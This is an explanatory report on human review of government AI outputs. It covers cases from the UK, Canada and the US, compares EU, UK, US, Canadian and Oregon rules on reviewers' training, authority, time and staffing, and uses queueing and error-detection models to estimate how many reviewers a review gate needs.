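# Human review of government AI outputs when reviewers are scarce

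## What is human review of a government AI output, and what is it for?

Human review of a government AI output means that a person checks an AI system's output before an agency releases it or acts on it. The output might be a fraud score on a benefit claim, a summary of a case file, a draft letter or a recommendation to grant a visa. A review gate is the step where this check happens. The reviewer may be an official, an analyst, a clinician or a contractor.

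Public agencies now use AI for a good deal of ordinary casework. The US Social Security Administration uses AI to flag possible errors in disability decisions (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), and some US states are bringing AI into Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), food assistance and unemployment claims. The usual reason for keeping a person in the process is that a wrong answer about eligibility can deprive someone of essential benefits, a danger raised in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026).

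The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) defines human review as a responsible person confirming that the output is correct, that it suits its purpose, and that it is "something they are willing to stand behind." For low-risk internal work, the reviewer only has to scan the output and verify the facts that would do harm if wrong, such as names, amounts and policy citations. An existing sign-off, such as closing a ticket, often serves as the record. This saves paperwork, but a closed ticket does not prove that anyone checked the output.

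### One request through the gate

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a review gate for advances of Universal Credit, a benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. A new claimant who cannot wait for the first payment can ask for part or all of it early. DWP paid 1.4 million of these advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. A machine learning model scores requests for fraud risk before DWP sends the money. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the tool, describes the steps in this process.

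The model uses live data from the claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. When the probability is high, the system refers the request to a DWP employee, adding it to their other pending work. The employee reviews the available evidence and approves or declines the advance. Flagged requests that the employee approves take a median of one day longer than requests that go through automatically.

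Other gates give the reviewer more choices, such as correcting a draft or escalating an uncertain case to a senior colleague. An override is a decision to change or reject the system's output. In the DWP case, an approval is an override because the flag pointed towards fraud, but it is an unusual one because the employee does not know that a model made the referral. DWP also hides the risk score and mixes in random control cases, so that a referral does not in itself amount to an accusation of fraud.

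DWP then uses the recorded decisions to check the model. By comparing flagged cases with random ones, it estimates that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud risk. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the same tool, also used the decisions and found that the model flagged some age groups more often even though reviewers confirmed fraud among them less often. The department said it would retrain the model.

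These figures depend on the reviewers being right. DWP counts a flag as correct when the reviewer refused payment, so a reviewer who wrongly refuses honest claimants makes the model look more accurate. Outsiders also cannot work out how often reviewers disagree with the flags. Staff rejected about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, according to a letter quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, but DWP does not publish how many requests the model flags.

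Two steps in the sequence, comparing the output with the evidence and releasing it, are easier to get wrong than they look. Karl Hopkins, a British public-sector practitioner, describes a court case in which AI-generated transcripts carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature (Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*). The opposing lawyers found 39 discrepancies by obtaining an independent transcript. Rereading the AI-generated transcripts would not have helped much. Hopkins also discusses a Florida case in which a lawyer told the court that he had removed invented authorities from an AI draft, but that the uncorrected version went to the court anyway. For this reason, Hopkins wants each approval tied to a specific version of the document.

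### Advice, automated decisions and later checks

An advisory output is a score, flag, summary, draft or recommendation that an official should weigh before deciding. An automated decision takes effect without an official weighing it. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* describes both, as well as cases in between. For electronic travel authorizations, software can check an application and grant final approval. Overseas visitor visas fall in between. Software approves the eligibility of routine applicants before an officer opens the file, and the officer then screens them for admissibility (security and criminality, among other things) and makes the final decision.

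The department also has a spreadsheet tool, Chinook, which gathers the details of an application into one view. It doesn't make or recommend decisions, but a tool like this can still shape them. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports immigration lawyers' objection that officers sometimes relied on the condensed view instead of reading the full application.

Advice can also become a decision when staff follow it by habit. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, gives the example of police in Durham, England, who used a tool that graded suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the grade. The EDPS treats this as a case of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence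 contradicts it. Frequent agreement alone doesn't prove automation bias, since a careful officer would also often agree with a good tool, and an outside observer can't tell the two apart. The EDPS recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the agency presume that the system is deciding and oversee it accordingly.

Human review can take place before or after a decision takes effect. At a review gate, the reviewer can stop a mistake before it affects anyone. An audit looks back at decisions already in force, usually a sample of them. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10% of logged decisions as an example and calls for a sample that includes both favourable and unfavourable ones. An appeal begins only when the affected person objects, so someone who never learns of an error has no reason to appeal. Audits can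 reveal patterns that no single file would show, and appeals can restore lost money, but both come too late to help someone pay rent that was due before the error was corrected.

### The tier of a system and the tier of an output

A tier is a risk class that determines how much review a system or an output gets. Agencies assign tiers to whole systems, usually before launch. A model or rule within the system may then assign a tier to each output, perhaps thousands of times a day. People often confuse these two decisions, partly because both use labels like "low risk".

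The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory questionnaire, with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, that assigns an automated decision system an impact level from I to IV. One assessed system handles recalculations of Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit, when new information about an old claim could mean the claimant was paid too much or too little. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* put the system at Level I, the lowest, where decisions may go out without direct human involvement.

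That tier applies to the system. Each output also gets a tier, which matters more to the individual claimant. The model sorts each recalculation by its likely result: an increase in benefit, a decrease, or no change. The programme closes the "no change" items, with random spot checks, and gives officers the others as priorities. The department says the worst case is that the model labels a claim "no change" when the claimant is owed a higher rate. An officer may then never look at the file unless a spot check selects it or the claimant asks about it.

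It is hard to say how often this happens. Employment and Social Development Canada reports that the model accurately identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90%. If this means that nine in ten closed claims had no change, one closure in ten is wrong. If it means that the model finds nine in ten of the claims that had no change, the share of wrong closures could be much smaller or larger. A Level 1 rating doesn't show how often closures are wrong.

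The visitor visa system has the same two layers. The system as a whole is rated Level 2, moderate impact, and each application gets a complexity tier. Das and colleagues found that the government's assessment explains little about how the tiers work. In the British case, a human decides requests that a fraud control flags, but other requests can go through automatically, even though DWP says that a human always makes the decision.

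*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, not just on appointing competent ones. Its experiment was small, with one task and one family of models, and did not test reviewers. But the argument needs little experimental support. Moving a system or an output to a tier with less review is a downgrade, and an agency can downgrade thousands of outputs by changing a threshold inside the model, without changing the system's official tier.

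### What the reviewer is there to do

Officials often haven't decided what human review is for. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles that a law might give to a person in an automated process, including correcting errors, giving reasons, taking the blame, slowing things down and preserving jobs. They complain that policymakers rarely say which role they want. Unless the role is clear, nobody can tell whether the reviewer is succeeding or what the reviewer needs to succeed.

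Catching errors is the most familiar purpose of review. To do it, a reviewer needs information from outside the output, enough skill to notice that something is off, time to look it up and authority to correct it. It is less clear whether the reviewer should also see how confident the system was. The EDPS checklist recommends displaying confidence scores, while DWP deliberately hides them. Each approach probably suits a different kind of output. A fraud flag only brings a file to an employee's attention, and the employee can decide the case from scratch without knowing the score. Someone checking a draft or a summary has to see it, and then it helps to know where the system was unsure. Reasons for the output help too, but some systems can't produce them. The Canadian department answered "No" when the questionnaire asked whether its recalculation model could produce reasons for its recommendations.

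Judging unusual cases is a different job, because an output can follow the system's rules correctly and still be wrong for the person. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a medical risk estimate that assumes blood transfusions are available, which works for most patients but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. A benefits office might similarly see a claimant whose hardship left no paperwork. To handle such cases, the reviewer needs experience of the programme and permission to depart from the usual answer. Review time also varies a lot. The EDPS points out that confirming that a photograph shows a person driving is quicker than judging whether it shows an offence.

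Agencies also want a person who answers for the result. Oregon asks reviewers to be able to say, before release, "If this is wrong, it's on me". This is fair when the reviewer could have stopped the output. In Poland's public employment service, between 2014 and 2019, advisers had formal power to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support. But the EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and unclear guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Blaming such an adviser for a bad classification would be easy but would fix little. Crootof and colleagues describe a similar case in the US Navy, which charged a destroyer's captain with homicide after a fatal collision in 2017, although two helmsmen had misread which station was steering the ship because the display was so small. Reviewers therefore need authority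 they can use in practice. The EDPS checklist includes writing the power to override into the job description and providing a way to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

Human review also serves fair procedure, the expectation that someone has considered the person's own case and can explain the outcome. Legal duties differ between countries, but the practical need is much the same everywhere. The reviewer must read what the applicant sent and have time to give reasons that fit it. A human signature doesn't guarantee this. Das and colleagues quote a Reddit user whose friend applied for a Canadian transit visa with C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. The refusal said that his finances were insufficient. Officers make all refusals in that system, but the friend could not tell what would have been enough.

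A reviewer can sign off on an AI output without having the information, skill, authority or time to review it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that weaken human control while keeping the appearance of it. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications of language models, distinguishes ceremonial sign-off from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), the psychologist Nicolas Spatola asks whether officials interpret outputs or "merely ratify them". Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say in *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), a report on public benefits, that existing research gives no concrete answer about which form of review works best in that setting.

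### More outputs, and the same reviewers

US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, up from 1,757 the year before (GovExec, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). About half, 1,818, were in operation or on trial (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026). These totals are a poor guide to how much there is to review because they count uses, not outputs, and one use may produce ten draft letters a week while another produces a million scores. But agencies often buy AI to handle large volumes of work. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the example of processing millions of benefit claims.

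Staff spend some of the time an AI tool saves on checking its output. Hopkins imagines a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but takes an experienced member of staff fifteen minutes to verify. The tool may still be worth using, but it moves work to the people who are hardest to replace. An installed model can process another hundred thousand files with more computing power. To add reviewers, an agency has to find the money, recruit people, teach them the programme's rules and the system's typical mistakes, and then trust them to reject outputs. Reviewer capacity, meaning the hours of adequate review a team can supply in a given period, grows only as fast as the agency can complete those steps.

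Many agencies also start out short of staff. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues describe understaffed US state agencies experimenting with AI for benefits, one of which claimed its system had eliminated a massive backlog of claims in a month. In Canada, Employment Insurance recalculations ran at about 300,000 a year and passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department built a model to reduce the backlog, but the officers who know how to check the model's work are the ones who had fallen behind.

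## What do the rules demand of the reviewer, and do they provide staff or time?

Most rules on government AI require reviewers to have some training and the freedom to disagree with the system, but few address whether reviewers have time to use that training and freedom. Six sets of rules roughly show the range: two from the European Union and one each from the US federal government, the United Kingdom, Canada and Oregon. None sets a minimum number of reviewers for a team or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. Where these rules mention time, the purpose is to get people a prompt answer rather than to give reviewers longer to think.

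### When a person has to be involved

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that contain safeguards.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An agency can therefore stay outside it by having an official make the decision, which tempts the agency to have the official just click "approve". EU data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidance they adopted in 2018. Under the guidance, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The official needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

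The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it supplied information while its clients made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no way to get an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the scoring company wouldn't have to.

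The case concerned a private lender, but the reasoning matters for public agencies too. A score may fall under Article 22 even if an official signs the decision, when the official nearly always follows the score. The EDPS similarly recommends presuming that a heavily relied-on system is making the decision. But the court gave no measure of strong reliance, such as a minimum rate of overrides, so an agency can't easily tell whether Article 22 applies to its own use of scores.

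The UK inherited Article 22 and has replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), which Parliament amended at the same time, applies the same test to police and other law enforcement bodies. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't cover earlier decisions.

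The bigger change is what happens when a decision fails the test. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describing a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A British agency now has more freedom to automate decisions, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. It must tell people about the decision, let them put their case and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

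This could greatly reduce staffing needs, because an agency that once needed an official for every significant decision may now need one only for the decisions that people challenge. That is sensible for some decisions, but it replaces review before a decision takes effect with something closer to an appeal.

In the US, OMB, the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies in April 2025. Its main safeguards apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it, so adding a reviewer doesn't by itself take a system out of that category, though it can take a European system outside Article 22. Agencies had a year to put the safeguards in place. They must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer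 grants a waiver.

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases the required human involvement on a system's impact level, which is set by a questionnaire. Systems at Levels I and II can make decisions without direct human involvement, while Levels III and IV require a person to take part at defined points in the process. The visitor visa system is at Level II, so the directive would not by itself require an officer to make the refusals.

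The EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems by risk, has the most detailed oversight duties of the six, but they don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, which include many in benefits, policing and migration, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. High-risk systems already in service by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office that launches a system in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could run it for more than two and a half years before the AI Act's oversight duties apply, though the GDPR would still cover it.

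The State of Oregon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2026) is also narrow in scope, but in a different way. It covers generative AI, which produces new content, and agentic AI, which pursues goals and takes actions with limited human intervention. It excludes systems that use only data analytics, statistical modelling or machine learning, on the grounds that agencies have used these for many years. The policy would therefore cover a chatbot that drafts letters about benefits, but not a machine learning model that scores claims for fraud, like the one DWP uses.

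### Who reviews, and what they have to know

No rule here sets a grade or profession for the ordinary reviewer. M-25-21 requires "operators" to have sufficient periodic training, specific to the system, in how to interpret its output and act on it. The agency decides how often to give this training. An agency must also appoint someone who had no part in developing the system to review its impact assessment, but that person does not check the system's daily output.

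The AI Act splits the job between the provider that builds a system and the deployer that uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". That phrase is the closest any of the six comes to a general duty to resource the reviewer. The article does not define "necessary support", and its next paragraph leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

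A separate AI Act duty, on AI literacy, already covers staff who work with any AI system. Organisations had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy until July 2026, when the EU weakened the duty to taking measures to support its development. Under the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The stricter training duty for people who oversee high-risk systems remains, but agencies don't have to comply with it until December 2027.

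Canada's training requirements rise with the impact level. The directive requires no training at Level I, documentation on the system's design and functions at Level II, and completion of training courses at Level III. At Level IV, the courses recur, and the department needs a way to verify that staff took them. These requirements are sensible and easy to audit, but an employee can complete a course and still be unable to spot a wrong recommendation.

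Oregon requires each agency to specify what a reviewer must check, who may review and who gives final approval. The state's earlier interim guidance required the reviewer's seniority to match the importance of the content, but the June 2026 guidance refers instead to "a responsible individual". The state's technology office is due to develop a training programme for all agencies.

The State of Oregon's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) requires the same office's approval for generative and agentic uses beyond a set of pre-approved tools. A form establishes the risk level, and riskier proposals need more paperwork. The State of Oregon's *Higher-risk use cases requirements* (2026) lists a risk register with safeguards, a testing plan, a monitoring plan and a public disclosure that identifies where a person is in the loop. The specifications for uses that affect rights or safety are still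 in development. So far the list doesn't include the number of reviewers or the time they would need, which seems an odd omission from paperwork the state uses to decide whether a project should go ahead.

### The power to say no

The AI Act is the most explicit about overrides. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse any particular output, and stop the system safely. These are partly design requirements. A caseworker's screen with an "accept" button and no way to reject would be hard to reconcile with them, however well the agency had trained the caseworker.

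British law sets a similar requirement through the word "meaningful". The Act doesn't list what a reviewer must be able to do, but ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, under *Part 5 Data protection and privacy*. Lawyers already interpret the test to mean that the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have authority to change the outcome, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. That commentary is about employers, but the same statutory wording would apply to a benefits agency.

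The regulator's own interpretation of the rules isn't settled. The ICO published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) as draft guidance for consultation in March 2026 and said it would withdraw the older version once the new one was finished. Organisations seem to need the guidance, since the accompanying *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

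M-25-21 is looser. It requires agencies to ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability" suitable for the use and, when practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. It doesn't say that a reviewer may reject an individual output. Some of this looseness allows for cases where waiting for human approval would defeat the purpose, such as OMB's example of an automatic safety mechanism that has to act immediately to prevent harm.

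A formal power to override is also less useful than it appears when the reviewer is overworked, as the Polish employment advisers were. Even together, the six sets of rules would not require an office like theirs to hire another adviser.

### Time and staff

The table compares the six on the five points.

| Rule | Who reviews | Training | Power to override | Time | Number of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
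| US memorandum M-25-21, for high-impact AI | "Operators"; no grade set | Periodic and specific to the system | "Intervention", plus a fail-safe when practicable | "Timely" human review for people affected | Not set |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk AI (from December 2027) | People with competence and authority | Required; no content or hours set | Explicit, including a way to stop the system | Not set | Two people per remote biometric match, with exceptions |
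| GDPR Article 22 | Someone able to change the decision, under regulators' guidance | Not set | Follows from the right to human intervention | Reply to a request within one month, extendable by two | Not set |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Someone whose involvement is "meaningful" | Not set | Follows from "meaningful", on lawyers' reading | Not set for the review itself | Not set |
| Canada's directive | A person, at Levels III and IV | From documentation at Level II to recurring courses at Level IV | Human involvement at Levels III and IV | Not set | Not set |
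| Oregon's June 2026 guidance | A "responsible individual" | State programme planned | Reviewer approves release | Not set | Not set |

Article 14 is the only rule in the table that sets a number of reviewers. It does so for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by matching faces on camera against a database. An agency may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. This roughly doubles the review hours for each match, but it doesn't limit how many matches the same two people may check in a shift. EU or national law can also set the requirement aside as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the areas where a government would most want to use such a system.

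The rules on time mostly push reviewers to work quickly instead of giving them more time. Under M-25-21, people affected by an AI-enabled decision should have access to "timely human review" and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. In the UK, LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance from London's local government technology office and the law firm Shoosmiths, likewise calls for review that is timely, meaningful and competent. Claimants need prompt answers, but a manager with a backlog can read "timely" as an instruction to go faster, and the memorandum sets no minimum amount of attention to balance it.

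The GDPR gives an organisation one month to report what it has done about a request for human intervention, and up to two more months where the complexity and number of requests make this necessary. The extension allows for high volume, but it only postpones the deadline and doesn't give a stretched agency more staff hours for review.

M-25-21 covers money in slightly more detail. An agency's chief AI officer must advise its leadership on the resources needed to carry out the memorandum, and every impact assessment must summarise the direct costs of a high-impact use and any expected savings. Reviewers' wages would fit under direct costs. But an agency could still submit a complete form if it left them out, or if it counted all the hours the tool saves without subtracting the hours staff spend checking it.

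An office might have three trained reviewers, all with full authority to reject, and 10,000 outputs a week. If each reviewer works a 40-hour week with no breaks, each output gets about 43 seconds. The office could still meet every specific requirement in the table that applies to ordinary casework. Its critics would have to argue that 43 seconds isn't "meaningful" or "suitable", or that the reviewers lack "necessary support". They might well win, but probably only after the office had issued the outputs.

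More detailed standards could help. The AI Act presumes that a high-risk system complies if it follows harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law, reports that one of these standards, on quality management, has been published and the rest are still being developed. The European Commission must also issue guidelines on the duties in Articles 14 and 26, paying particular attention to the needs of local public authorities, among others. The standards and guidelines could cover reviewers' workload but don't have to.

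### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks the problem with these rules goes deeper than their wording on staff and time. For his 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and some required human input to be meaningful.

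His first criticism is that people can't do what these policies ask of them. He relies on experiments in which reviewers failed to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and the evidence for this has grown since. His second criticism, which follows from the first, is that requiring a reviewer who can't catch the errors makes a faulty system look safe. The agency can then adopt a tool that it might otherwise have had to defend, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who signed off.

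The survey is older than the AI Act, M-25-21 and the new British test, and these newer rules address parts of it. Article 14 names automation bias and requires that reviewers can remain aware of it, but knowing about a bias may do little to reduce it, particularly when reviewers spend 43 seconds on each file. Better wording doesn't resolve Green's criticism, which is mainly about other problems.

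He proposes that, before using the system, the agency should have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with approval through a democratic process.

Some of this proposal exists already. The impact assessment under M-25-21 has to cover the purpose, the expected benefit and an independent reviewer's comments, and an official has to sign to accept the risk. Public bodies covered by the AI Act will have to describe their human oversight in an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. Neither assessment has to test whether reviewers catch errors, and neither needs public approval. The full proposal would require a public process for each of the US government's thousands of AI uses, however minor, which would take up the kind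 of skilled staff that review gates already lack. Such a process makes more sense for systems that affect benefits, liberty or immigration status than for a tool that summarises meetings.

Defenders of the current rules reasonably reply that flexible wording lets agencies fit review to risk. Article 14 requires oversight to be commensurate with a system's risks, autonomy and context. Oregon accepts an ordinary sign-off in many cases, requires a review log only where an agency thinks one appropriate, and allows sampling for repetitive work such as converting scanned pages into text. Having an official read every scanned page would be wasteful, and a national rule such as ten minutes per output would be far too long for a photograph and far too short for a disputed disability claim.

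This is a good argument against setting one number for every agency, but a weaker one against making each agency produce its own. A rule could require an agency to estimate how many outputs it expects, how long a proper check takes and how many trained reviewers it has, and to publish these figures before launch. The agency could still decide how much review each output needs, and outsiders could hold it to the figures it published.

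## How many reviewers does a review gate need?

A review gate has enough reviewers only if the incoming work fits into the time they have. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes this condition as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time for one output at the depth the institution requires, and C is the reviewer time available in that period. When V × L exceeds C, some outputs get no review or each gets less than it should.

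Naito calls this an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The multiplication is hard to dispute, but an office may not know its own L or C.

### An invented office

A hypothetical benefits office uses an AI system to draft 400 decision letters a day. A proper check takes 6 minutes on average, and each reviewer has 5 hours a day for checking after meetings, breaks and other duties. One reviewer can check 50 letters a day, so eight reviewers would have exactly enough time, and ten would spend 80% of that time checking.

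With seven reviewers, capacity falls to 350 letters a day. The office can send out 50 letters a day unreviewed, cut each check to 5.25 minutes, or hold the extra letters. If it holds them, the backlog grows by 50 every working day. After 20 working days the backlog is 1,000 letters, and a new letter waits nearly three days. After 250 working days, roughly a year, a new letter waits about seven weeks. An office might choose to take 45 seconds off each check because that avoids both the backlog and unreviewed letters, and applicants would probably never notice.

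These figures also assume that no reviewers are ever away. If 15% are away on an average day, an office that employs ten has 8.5 at work, and they are busy 94% of the time. To have ten at work, it must employ about twelve.

The average review time of 6 minutes also rises if the AI system makes more errors, so the office needs more reviewers when the system becomes less reliable. Suppose that approving a letter takes 5 minutes, correcting one takes 15, and one letter in ten needs correction. If the share needing correction rises to one in five, the average review takes 7 minutes, and ten reviewers are busy 93% of the time.

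Naito suggests setting reviewers' workload from operational records. An institution would plot daily workload against missed defects, wrong approvals and later reversals, and keep the workload below the point where errors begin to rise. A new system has no such records, so the institution would have to start with a trial or a guess.

Naito shows that if total review work grows by a fixed percentage each year while staff numbers stay the same, extra reviewers delay overload surprisingly little. At 30% growth, doubling capacity delays it by 2.6 years. At that rate, ten reviewers in the invented office would be overloaded after about ten months, and twenty after about three and a half years. Naito is writing about patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit as much as they like, and excludes institutions that control their own caseload. A benefits office is somewhere in between,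 because the number of claimants may rise slowly but the office can decide to have AI produce three outputs per claim instead of one.

### Why eight reviewers are too few

Eight reviewers have enough time only if letters arrive evenly and all take equally long. Reviewers sometimes have nothing to do and sometimes face a rush, and they can't save the idle minutes for later, so a team with no spare capacity never reliably catches up. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026), which models doctors who confirm AI advice, sets the minimum at the smallest whole number of staff whose capacity exceeds the workload. For the invented office, that minimum is nine.

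To estimate how long an output waits before anyone starts on it, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula from queueing theory:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m/C

Here ρ is utilisation, the share of reviewer capacity that incoming work takes up, and ρ/(1 − ρ) is the congestion factor. The expression (1 + c²)/2 measures variability, where c² is the variance of handling times divided by the square of their average, so c² is zero when every output takes equally long and large when a few take far longer than the rest. The average human time per output is m, and C is again reviewer capacity, so m/C is the time the whole team takes to clear one output. Ten reviewers in the invented office clear one every 36 seconds.

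The table keeps the ten reviewers, sets the variability factor at 1 and adds letters.

| Letters a day | Utilisation | Congestion factor | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 80% | 4 | 2.4 minutes |
| 450 | 90% | 9 | 5.4 minutes |
| 475 | 95% | 19 | 11.4 minutes |
| 495 | 99% | 99 | 59.4 minutes |

Increasing the number of letters by about a quarter makes the average wait 25 times as long. At 100% utilization, the formula gives no finite wait because the queue keeps growing.

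Even so, few benefits offices would worry about a one-hour wait, though whether it matters depends on the output. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for controlling AI agents, ties the time allowed for a human response to the period in which an action can still be reversed. A reviewer who responds after an hour can still stop a letter that goes out overnight, but not a payment that leaves in ten minutes.

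The spare capacity is probably more valuable after something goes wrong. Suppose three of the ten reviewers are ill for a five-day week. At 400 letters a day, the office builds up a backlog of 250. Once everyone is back, it can clear an extra 100 a day, so it recovers in two and a half days. At 475 letters a day, the same week leaves a backlog of 625, and the full team can clear only 25 extra a day, so recovery takes five weeks. If a manager cut two reviewers because the team was idle for a fifth of the day, one bad week could leave a lasting backlog.

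The wait also depends on how much handling times vary. If every letter takes exactly 6 minutes, the variability factor is 0.5. If 95% of letters take 4 minutes and the other 5% take 44, the average is still 6 minutes, but the factor rises to about 1.56 and the wait roughly triples. An agency that records only average handling time would miss this difference.

The formula treats the team as a single, very fast reviewer. A version for ten separate reviewers with random handling times cuts the wait at 80% utilisation from 2.4 minutes to 1.2, but barely changes it at 99%, where the wait is 58 minutes. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* compares teams of six, ten and fifteen. At the same utilisation, work is less likely to wait in the larger teams, though waiting rises sharply in all three near full utilisation. A small office therefore needs proportionally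 more spare capacity than a large one.

### What each minute of review catches

None of this yet explains why a check should take 6 minutes instead of 3. For that, an agency needs to know how many errors survive a check of a given length. Bartolucci and Vivo assume this curve:

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr)

p(r) is the chance that an output contains an undetected error after r minutes of review. It starts at p₀, the error rate with no review, and falls towards p∞, the share of outputs with an error that no amount of checking finds. The reviewer's skill is κ, and a reviewer with a higher κ catches more of the detectable errors each minute.

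Suppose the AI system's letters have a 10% error rate, with a floor of 2% and a skill parameter of 0.3 per minute. These values are invented too.

| Minutes of review | Letters with a surviving error | Errors a day in 400 letters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 40 |
| 1 | 7.9% | 32 |
| 3 | 5.3% | 21 |
| 6 | 3.3% | 13 |

Reviewers catch 19 errors a day in the first three minutes of each check and only 8 more in the next three. The seven-person team would therefore do slightly better to shorten every check, which leaves about 15 errors a day, than to skip 50 letters at random, which leaves about 17. But this depends on how the number of errors caught rises with checking time. If a reviewer spends the first two minutes opening the file and finding the evidence, they catch nothing in that time, and shortening every check looks much worse.

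*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a version of the curve without the floor and traces it to search theory, which Koopman worked out in the 1940s. If someone searches steadily without getting a better idea of where the target is, the chance that they still haven't found it falls exponentially. This may describe how a reviewer finds a wrong figure in a long letter, but it seems a poor description of how they find an error of judgement, which they may either see at once or never see.

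Lijo also derives how long a reviewer should check, given the harm a missed error causes. In this derivation, as the model improves, a reviewer who knows its true error rate spends less time checking, and the share of outputs that go out with an error stays the same. That share falls only when the model is so good that checking isn't worthwhile. With the skill parameter used here, halving the error rate would justify cutting each check by about 2.3 minutes. The invented office would then need about three fewer reviewers, but its letters would be no more accurate.

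Lijo also tried other detection curves. The simple rules for checking time no longer held, but in every case, reviewers who overestimated the model's reliability spent no more time checking than those who judged it accurately, and let through at least as many errors.

### When missed errors come back

An error that gets through may come back as a complaint, an appeal or an overpayment that someone has to recover. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the human time an output takes is its review time plus rework, the time needed to correct any such error.

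Rework lengthens the queue by adding to the average time per output, which raises utilisation, and by making handling times more uneven. Most outputs need only a short check, but a few need hours. Suppose every error that gets past review in the invented office takes the same team an hour to fix. After 6-minute checks, 3.3% of letters come back, which adds 2 minutes to the average letter. The daily work rises from 40 hours to 53, but the ten reviewers have only 50 hours between them. The office now needs eleven reviewers to keep up, and thirteen to return to roughly 80% utilisation.

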